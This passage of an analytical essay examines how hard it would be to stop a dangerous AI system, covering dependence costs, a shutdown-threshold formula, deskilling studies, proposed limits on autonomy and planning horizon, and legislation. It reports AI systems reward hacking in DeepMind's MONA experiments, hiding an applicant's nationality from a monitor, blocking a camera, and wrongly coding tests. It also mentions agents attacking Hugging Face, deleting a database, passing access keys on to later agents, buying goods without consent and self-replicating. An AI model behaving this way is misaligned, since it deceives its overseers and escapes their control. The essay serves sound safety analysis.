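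The four companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information with METR, so its conclusion is better supported than an outsider's guess. But they took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. They could also remove private information from the report, and METR mentioned these removals explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

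The report's age is a bigger problem, because its findings describe the agents of nine months ago and several of the models in the business tests are newer. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

### Frozen accounts and visible data centres

Acquiring more resources can make a system easier to find and stop. Payments leave records, banks can freeze accounts, cloud companies can cut off customers, and a large data centre is hard to hide.

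This objection is strong for large amounts of computing power. Ten thousand chips at $2 an hour cost $480,000 a day, and a provider would probably want to know who was spending that much. But eight chips fit in a single server, and thousands of ordinary customers rent as many. Even a single copy of a system, without its own data centre, can do great harm if it has access such as a hospital administrator's password.

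Traces also help only if someone examines and understands them. Alibaba's team at first misread the traces ROME left, and a cloud company may never investigate a customer that pays on time.

Freezing accounts works best when companies act together. Suppose a system has accounts with five providers, and each provider independently has an 80% chance of finding and closing its account within a month. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the system probably still has at least one account to run on. If the providers share what they find, discovering one account can lead them to the other four. They may hesitate to share, because a mistake would cut off an innocent customer.

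Cryptocurrency makes it harder to freeze an AI system's money, because a system that holds the keys to its own wallet doesn't need a bank. Axios notes that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy, where they can set up businesses and exchange funds. The system still has to find someone who will rent it chips in return for cryptocurrency, and governments can require those providers to check who their customers are. How much this would help depends on how many providers are outside the reach of such rules.

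The self-funding agents mentioned in the *Singapore Consensus* make this more than theoretical, but they don't show that such agents could keep running when someone tries to stop them. The business tests measured agents' income when people supplied the accounts, and METR judged how well agents could hold on to a company's chips. Neither tested whether an agent could pay for its own computing while banks and providers tried to cut it off.

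## Delegation: when switching the system off becomes costly

People who depend on an AI system pay for its computing, so the system does not need money of its own. They also lose something if anyone switches it off.

Dependence usually starts with sensible savings. When the manufacturer's purchasing agent takes over the routine orders, the two buyers who used to place them still know the suppliers and could take the work back in an afternoon. A year later they have forgotten who delivers late and whose prices are negotiable. One leaves, and the owner does not replace her, then cancels the old ordering software because nobody uses it any more. By then the warehouse plans its shifts from the agent's delivery forecasts, and the accountant takes her figures from the agent's records.

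The off switch works just as it did on the first day, but using it would now disrupt the warehouse and the accounts as well as the purchasing, solely because the agent did its job.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose people suspect that a system is dangerous. Let *m* be their probability that it is, and *H* the harm it will do if it is dangerous and keeps running. Stopping it causes a loss *C*, whether or not the suspicion is right, and an attempt to stop it succeeds with probability *s*.

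If people leave the system on, they expect to lose *m* × *H*. If they try to stop it, they pay *C* and still face the harm when the stop fails, so they expect to lose *C* + *m* × (1 − *s*) × *H*. Trying to stop it is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*m* > *C*/(*sH*)

The table gives this threshold when *H* is 1,000 units.

| Cost of stopping | If a stop always works | If it works half the time |
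|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 300 | 30% | 60% |
| 600 | 60% | Never worth trying |

Dependence and unreliable shutdown make each other worse. When the cost of stopping rises from 10 to 300, the threshold rises by 29 percentage points if a stop always works and by 58 points if it works half the time. They can also have the same cause. When the employees who set up a system leave, the company loses people who could do the work by hand, and it may also lose the only people who know where else the system is running.

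The formula assumes that people lose *C* even when the stop fails. That is realistic if a company shuts down its own copy of a system and loses the service, while another copy continues to do harm. If the system keeps working despite the command, the company loses almost nothing by trying, and the threshold stays close to *C*/*H*.

A larger *H* lowers the threshold, so people should be quicker to stop a system with a long planning horizon and a lot of autonomy. But if dependence on the system makes *C* grow as fast as *H*, the threshold doesn't fall. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If a company would bear only a tenth of the harm and ignores the rest, it counts 1,000 units of harm as 100. It then waits until its suspicion reaches 10% if *C* is 10, and never stops the system if *C* is 300.

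### Waiting for more evidence

A higher threshold lengthens the intervention delay, because people need more evidence before they act. Suppose employees start with a 0.1% suspicion that the system is dangerous and see one odd event a week. If each event is twice as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one, it doubles the odds of danger. The suspicion passes 1% after four weeks, 30% after nine and 60% after eleven. Waiting nine weeks instead of four allows 2.25 times as much harm if the weekly harm stays constant, and 34 times as much if it doubles each week.

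The loss from stopping the system may also grow while people wait. Suppose it is 10 units in the first month and rises by 10 every month as more work moves to the system, which raises the threshold by one percentage point a month. If the suspicion starts at 0.5% and grows by half a point a month, it never reaches the threshold. By month 40, people think there is a one-in-five chance that the system is dangerous, and the formula still implies that they should leave it on. They could have avoided this by handing over no more work once they had doubts, which would have meant a much smaller loss than a shutdown.

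A short pause is also less disruptive than a shutdown, so people can order one on weaker evidence. OpenAI applies this principle in its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

### Operators out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft. Engineers automated a process because they thought the human operator was unreliable, then left the same operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they failed.

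Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting until the process swings back and forth around its target. But people take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

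Watching a system work is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display they are watching. A user who only observes a highly autonomous agent is in this position.

She also saw one reason dependence can stay hidden for years. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and still used what they had learned from doing so, but their successors would not have that experience. A company that tries working without its AI system in the second year may therefore manage well and conclude that it will always be able to.

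People do not always give up control willingly. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She drew on studies of operators and observations like this one, but did not measure how fast skills fade.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

A Polish study tried to measure the effect among doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on or off.

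Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, when the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

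| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and concentrated less without it.

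If they are right, switching the tool off became harmful even though using it had not made the doctors better than they were before. With the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% when they later worked without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate with the tool was also lower than their rate before they started using it.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped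 to test this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

The decline was also uneven. Among the five women the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The study is a reason to take quick loss of skill seriously, even among very experienced people, but it doesn't show how much of the 6-point drop comes from AI, or whether a few weeks of practice would reverse it.

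### What it costs to lose widely used software

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers around the world, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage still disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest US companies, including every airline among them and about three-quarters of the top banks and healthcare organizations.

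In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the insurance services firm Parametrix estimated these companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. It estimated an average loss of $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, and expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. By 24 July more than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

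Losing some of their computers for five days therefore cost these companies nearly four times $1.4 billion, the threshold Stix and colleagues set for a bounded loss of control. By that standard, successfully shutting down an AI system could itself be a disaster.

The CrowdStrike outage is only a rough guide to how disruptive stopping an AI system would be. It was an accident, and companies lost whole computers rather than one service. People who stop a system on purpose can pick the hour and warn its users, which should reduce the disruption. But CrowdStrike's customers got their old software back once engineers had repaired it, while people who switch off a system because it is misaligned may be without a usable one for months.

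*H* determines whether a cost of this size should deter anyone from stopping the system. Suppose *C* is $5.4 billion and the stop is certain to work. If the system could do $10 billion of damage, about as much as the NotPetya worm did, stopping it is worthwhile only when suspicion exceeds 54%. If it could cause the pandemic that Stix and colleagues price at $120 trillion, the threshold falls to about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. A cost like CrowdStrike's is therefore a poor reason to leave a potentially catastrophic system running. Dependence becomes a serious obstacle in such cases only if stopping the system would also be close to catastrophic. Stix and colleagues put the loss from shutting down a fully automated economy at $16.7 trillion, which would raise the threshold for the same pandemic to 14%.

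Managers may still wait too long if they don't believe the larger figure. They can see what a day without the system would cost, whereas the pandemic is a scenario in a report.

### How much AI companies rely on their own systems

AI companies have handed over more of their work to AI than most companies have. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explains that this figure is a share of code, though it is often misread as a share of staff.

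Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives figures for research work beyond coding. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between Claude and people.

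IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development") describes how Anthropic estimated the 26%. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. If both models overrate Claude's part, the 26% is too high. People see little of the agents' work directly. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

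These shares don't measure how much Anthropic would lose by switching Claude off, since people might do the same work almost as fast. In July METR (2026) published an estimate that comes closer. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code per person as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each line is still worth as much, a standard economic model gives an overall speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Without the coding agents, a researcher would then work at 35% of the present pace. But AI tends to write longer code, and people use it for things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. If useful code per person has grown only fourfold, the speed-up is 2.

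Access to internal data has not settled the matter for outsiders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably explains most of the speedup. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

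Some developers no longer want to work without AI. In February METR reported that this had disrupted its experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers, because more of them were refusing to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, and disliking work without AI is different from being unable to do it. The Decoder adds that developers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, a finding that Anthropic itself cites. This mistake can delay a shutdown. If managers think stopping would lose them 300 units when the real loss would be 150, they will wait until their suspicion reaches 30% instead of 15%.

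For an AI company, much of the cost of stopping comes from competitors that keep going. Suppose stopping alone costs a company 300 units, 250 of them from losing customers to rivals. If every company stopped together, each would lose only 50, and with *H* at 1,000 the threshold for stopping would fall from 30% to 5%. Each company may therefore be right, by its own calculation, to keep its system running even when all of them would do better to stop together.

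### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden advance in AI capabilities. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, the institutions can function without most people and have less reason to respond to what people want. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

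In the formula, *C* rises until stopping is no longer a practical option, and the people who would suffer the harm no longer make the decision. *H* also grows, but the people who do decide may not count it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same process as small disruptions that build up and weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. An attempt to switch off systems that supply food or electricity could be such an event.

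This argument is about incentives, and there is little data yet to test it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their place. That is open to doubt, because companies whose customers have lost their incomes will sell less, and while elections still matter, voters who lose their jobs can elect governments that restrict AI.

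Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, largely because of safety concerns.

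If they are right, hospitals and power companies will have years to notice that they are becoming dependent and to respond. Anthropic's move from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that organizations can change much faster, but an AI company handing over software work is close to the easiest case.

What Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen if change is slow, because their argument is about the direction of change rather than its speed. Airlines took decades to become so dependent on networked computers that one bad update could ground their flights. The obstacles that slow adoption can also slow a return to the old way of working. A hospital that needed five years to train staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators before using an AI system may need years to do without it. The disagreement is mainly about whether institutions will use the extra time to preserve their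 ability to switch their systems off. Kapoor and colleagues do not assume they will. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

### Keeping the cost of stopping low

A company can keep *C* low by paying for a backup. Suppose a backup cuts the cost of stopping from 300 units to 10, and people come to believe there is a 20% chance that the system will do 1,000 units of harm. Without the backup, stopping costs more than the 200 units of harm they expect, so they leave the system on. With it, they stop the system at a cost of 10 units and are 190 better off. If there is a one-in-ten chance of such a situation each year, the backup is worth up to 19 units a year. In most years it will look like waste, so a manager trying to cut costs may cancel it.

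The backup has to work when the main system is off. For the manufacturer, it could be the old ordering software and one buyer who still places some orders by hand. A second AI agent built on the same model would be a poor choice because it would probably have the same faults as the first.

Using several suppliers has a similar weakness, because their products could all have to stop together if they run on one company's model. If three unrelated systems each handle a third of the orders, the owner can switch off one and lose at most a third of the service, or less if the other two have spare capacity. After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* advised insurers to spread their risk across industries, service providers and companies of different sizes. It also noted that businesses relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using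 cloud systems, so how a company runs its software also affects how disruptive a shutdown is.

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them time on a simulator. The Polish centres already switched their tool off on certain days, but the detection rate without it still fell, so occasional practice may not be enough. Bainbridge also warned that simulators can't cover faults nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

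She thought engineers should make shutdown automatic where stopping is simple and causes little disruption. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something has to keep it stable. She advised against building a process if it can fail within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

In a shutdown drill, people switch the system off for an hour or a day and work without it. They get practice, and they can measure *C* instead of guessing it. A drill would show the manufacturer that the warehouse relies on the agent's forecasts, which the owner may not have known. Drills are less informative about *s*, because a system that would resist a permanent shutdown has little reason to resist one that ends in an hour. A drill can also make *C* look smaller than it is if managers hold it on a quiet Sunday and tell everyone in advance.

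## Would limiting planning horizon and autonomy reduce the harm?

Backups and shutdown drills make stopping a system less disruptive. Some researchers want to go further and limit how far ahead a system may plan, or how long it may act alone. Their proposals also test the argument that a failed shutdown does more harm when the system has a longer planning horizon and more autonomy. If that is right, limiting either should reduce the harm.

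### What the proposals would restrict

Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to escape human control. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if it was trained with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. The only specific resource they suggest measuring is *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model.

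Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. A common rule multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text and by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, so Llama is over the threshold, although by itself it only produces text and has no long-term goal. The measure can also miss dangerous systems, because it leaves out the computation an agent does while working. Osogami points out that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from this computation.

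*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for limiting autonomy instead. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by what the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what inputs |
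| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code |

Mitchell and colleagues then compare benefits and risks across these levels. Greater autonomy makes an accurate system more useful, but it makes errors more harmful. At the lower levels, an error may lead the system to use the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one error can cause others, and at the top level nothing limits how far the outcome departs from what people wanted. Agents become more helpful with each level, but people are also more likely to lose their jobs or trust the agent too much. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that systems people partly control offer a better balance, and that developers should not build fully autonomous ones.

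Their conclusion agrees with the argument but is weak evidence for it, because they drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and did not measure how much harm agents at each level had done.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row. If experience shows that sequences of up to 999 actions carry very low risk, he would let an agent take 1,000. He prefers counting actions to monitoring their effects, because an agent can record everything it does, but nobody can observe all of a complex environment. He assumes that single actions are harmless under normal conditions, since developers can find and exclude harmful ones. But he thinks nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions are harmless when an agent has chosen them to work together.

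Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction, which one ordinary action is unlikely to cause. His assumption fails for smaller disasters, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups needed only one command. His way of raising the limit is also weak, because an agent could behave well for 999 actions and its good record would be no evidence of how it would act on the thousandth. He acknowledges a similar problem, that an agent could behave well until a date by which people have put it to use.

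*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would have no autonomy and would not act in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use the theories to answer questions and give the uncertainty of each answer. People could also use it to supervise agents, by asking how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

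The manufacturer's purchasing agent would fare very differently under these proposals. The table assumes that it takes 20 actions a day.

| Proposal | What would happen to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: no highly capable long-term planning agents | Allowed, unless it could plan far better than people |
| Mitchell and colleagues: no fully autonomous agents | Allowed, if it used only the ordering tools it was given |
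| Osogami: a limit on actions in a row | Has to stop every five days if the limit is 100 actions |
| Scientist AI: no actions | Can only advise, so the owner signs or cancels each contract |

The two bans would not have saved the owner's suppliers, because they are meant for more dangerous systems. The other two proposals would have given the owner a chance to intervene within days instead of months. The owner would still have had to recognise that cancelling a good supplier was a mistake, even though it looked like a saving at the time.

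### Training a system one step at a time

A system that plans only one step ahead may still be useful for long tasks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to achieve this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its present and future rewards together. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to maximize only the reward for its next action, as if the discount factor *g* were 0. That reward includes a judgement by an overseer, either a person or another model, of how useful the action will be later. The system can therefore learn to work towards distant results, but only by steps that the overseer expects to help.

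MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers withheld.

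For the second setting, Farquhar and colleagues made up loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant earned only $355 a year more than she spent. The model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low when the application listed her as Welsh, but that she had very little disposable income when it listed her as English. The monitor rarely flagged this. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The other model scored higher only because it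 conveyed the nationality.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. It earned 1 unit per box and lost 0.01 per move. A camera monitored the hole and ended the run when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in two. The second box made this worthwhile if blocking the camera took fewer than 100 extra moves, but the agent had to look far enough ahead to count the reward for that box.

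Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training took into account. An agent trained on one step at a time did not learn to block the camera, but agents became more likely to block it as the horizon grew. When the overseer's judgement was unreliable, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, but agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without blocking the camera.

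This is the most direct evidence that lengthening a system's horizon can by itself turn acceptable behaviour into harmful behaviour. But the grid was a toy environment, and the two settings with language models had only two steps each. None of the three settings involved a shutdown, so the results are better evidence about how likely a system is to learn a harmful plan than about how much damage the plan would do if people could not stop it. People may also find a system's mistakes easier to notice and undo if an overseer has understood every kind of step it takes, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test this.

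MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

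Because of this loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They wrote this in January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, so the case for accepting some loss of performance is stronger now.

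### Short steps that add up to a long plan

Limiting each agent may not limit what many agents do together. An agent that has to stop after a day can leave notes or access keys for the next one, as agents at OpenAI did, so the work can continue. Agents can also work at the same time. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had been allowed 100 actions, together they could have taken 120,000.

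Osogami opposes regulating the computation agents use while working, partly because agents store results and reuse them later, so nobody can say where one run ends and the next begins. His own limit on action sequences has the same problem. A regulator could address it by keeping one count of actions for all agents that share notes or passwords, and restarting the count only after a human has reviewed what they pass on. This would be manageable inside one company but much harder if agents kept their notes on outside websites.

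Farquhar and colleagues found that two systems can carry out a harmful plan together even if neither plans both steps. In a variation on the loan experiment, one model rewrote each application and a second model, which was no longer learning, made a decision from it. The first model earned a reward if that decision was right, rather than being rewarded according to the overseer's judgement. It again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the second model's decisions followed the tone. Training on one step at a time did not help because the reward for the first model's step still depended on the second model's decision.

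A chain of short steps can work like a long plan if something outside the steps, such as a reward or a user's instruction, favours those that help in the long run. Without that, an agent can still do lasting damage, for example by making one careless change to a database after another, but it has no reason to accept a loss in one step for the sake of a later one. Splitting up a long plan therefore weakens the incentive to stay running and gather resources (premise 2) more than it reduces the harm that accumulates before anyone notices.

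### Approvals that nobody reads

Limits on autonomy depend on people reviewing the actions an agent proposes. If the agent proposes 600 actions a day and each review takes a minute, reviewing them all takes ten hours. A reviewer with other work to do will start to approve actions without reading them.

If a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each harmful step, a plan with fifty such steps gets through about once in 200 tries. If the reviewer rushes and that chance falls to 1%, the plan gets through about 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent needs approval only five times, and the reviewer studies each request closely enough to have a 50% chance of seeing the problem. The plan then gets through about 3% of the time. Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes the reviews are independent, but it suggests that a few careful approvals can protect people better than many quick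 ones.

If the agent decides which actions need approval, it may fail to ask, as Operator did when it bought goods without consent. A fixed rule outside the agent, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, is more reliable because it applies whatever the agent concludes about the risk.

MONA avoids the time pressure by collecting the overseer's judgements during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could spend far longer on a judgement than would be practical during use, and could even base it on a whole research project. But the system still gains by making its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

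### Fast accidents

Limiting the software's planning horizon would not have reduced Knight Capital's losses, but limiting its number of actions would have reduced them greatly. If the software had been required to stop for a human after 10,000 of its 4 million orders, it would have stopped in about seven seconds and, at its average rate of loss, lost about $1.2 million instead of more than $460 million. A firm that trades this fast might find that limit too low to work with on an ordinary day, but even a limit of 400,000 orders would have prevented about nine-tenths of the loss.

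Limiting planning horizon or autonomy doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, unless that action needs approval. A shorter horizon could make such accidents more common by making agents less careful.

The objection is therefore right about planning horizon but mostly wrong about autonomy. None of the damaging failures of 2026 clearly required a plan longer than a few days, which is consistent with this conclusion.

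### Lost benefits and competitors

A company that makes its agents stop for approval slows down every task, including the great majority in which nothing would have gone wrong, and it may lose customers to competitors that don't do the same. As with stopping a system that people depend on, each company loses much less if all of them accept the limit together, which is a reason to put it into law.

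A national law doesn't cover developers in other countries. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that this is why some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the pause with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to have a law, but it doesn't address the worry about foreign competitors. Their bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

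A national limit protects against some harms better than others. Limiting a hospital's own agent protects the hospital's records from being corrupted by that agent, whatever other countries do. But a national limit offers little protection against a self-replicating system built abroad, which can spread across borders as the one in Palisade's experiment did.

### What the law says

Neither California nor the European Union sets a maximum planning horizon or a maximum time that an agent may act alone.

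California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. In the second case, the law treats autonomy as part of what makes the conduct dangerous. Developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or injury. The $1 billion threshold is close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues' category of bounded loss of control begins. The law's definition suits sudden failures better than slow ones, in which no single incident may be large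 enough to count.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess four risks from their most advanced models, including loss of control. The capabilities they should consider include long-horizon planning and the ability to operate autonomously. Developers set their own criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further, but it is not law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction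 or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold Llama 3.1 would have exceeded, until a new federal department had set rules.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
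- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, also gave the new department the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands". The traits in the list mostly concern how much a system could do or how well it could hide what it was doing. None of them limits how far ahead a system plans or how long it works between human checks, so a system could have one of these traits and still need approval for every action.

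Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Waiting for harm is a poor policy if the harm is irreversible, which is the point of premise 4. Reason's complaint that the bill would ban today's AI is harder to answer. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, the ban would cover leading models that companies now use with close supervision, as well as any that run unattended for weeks.
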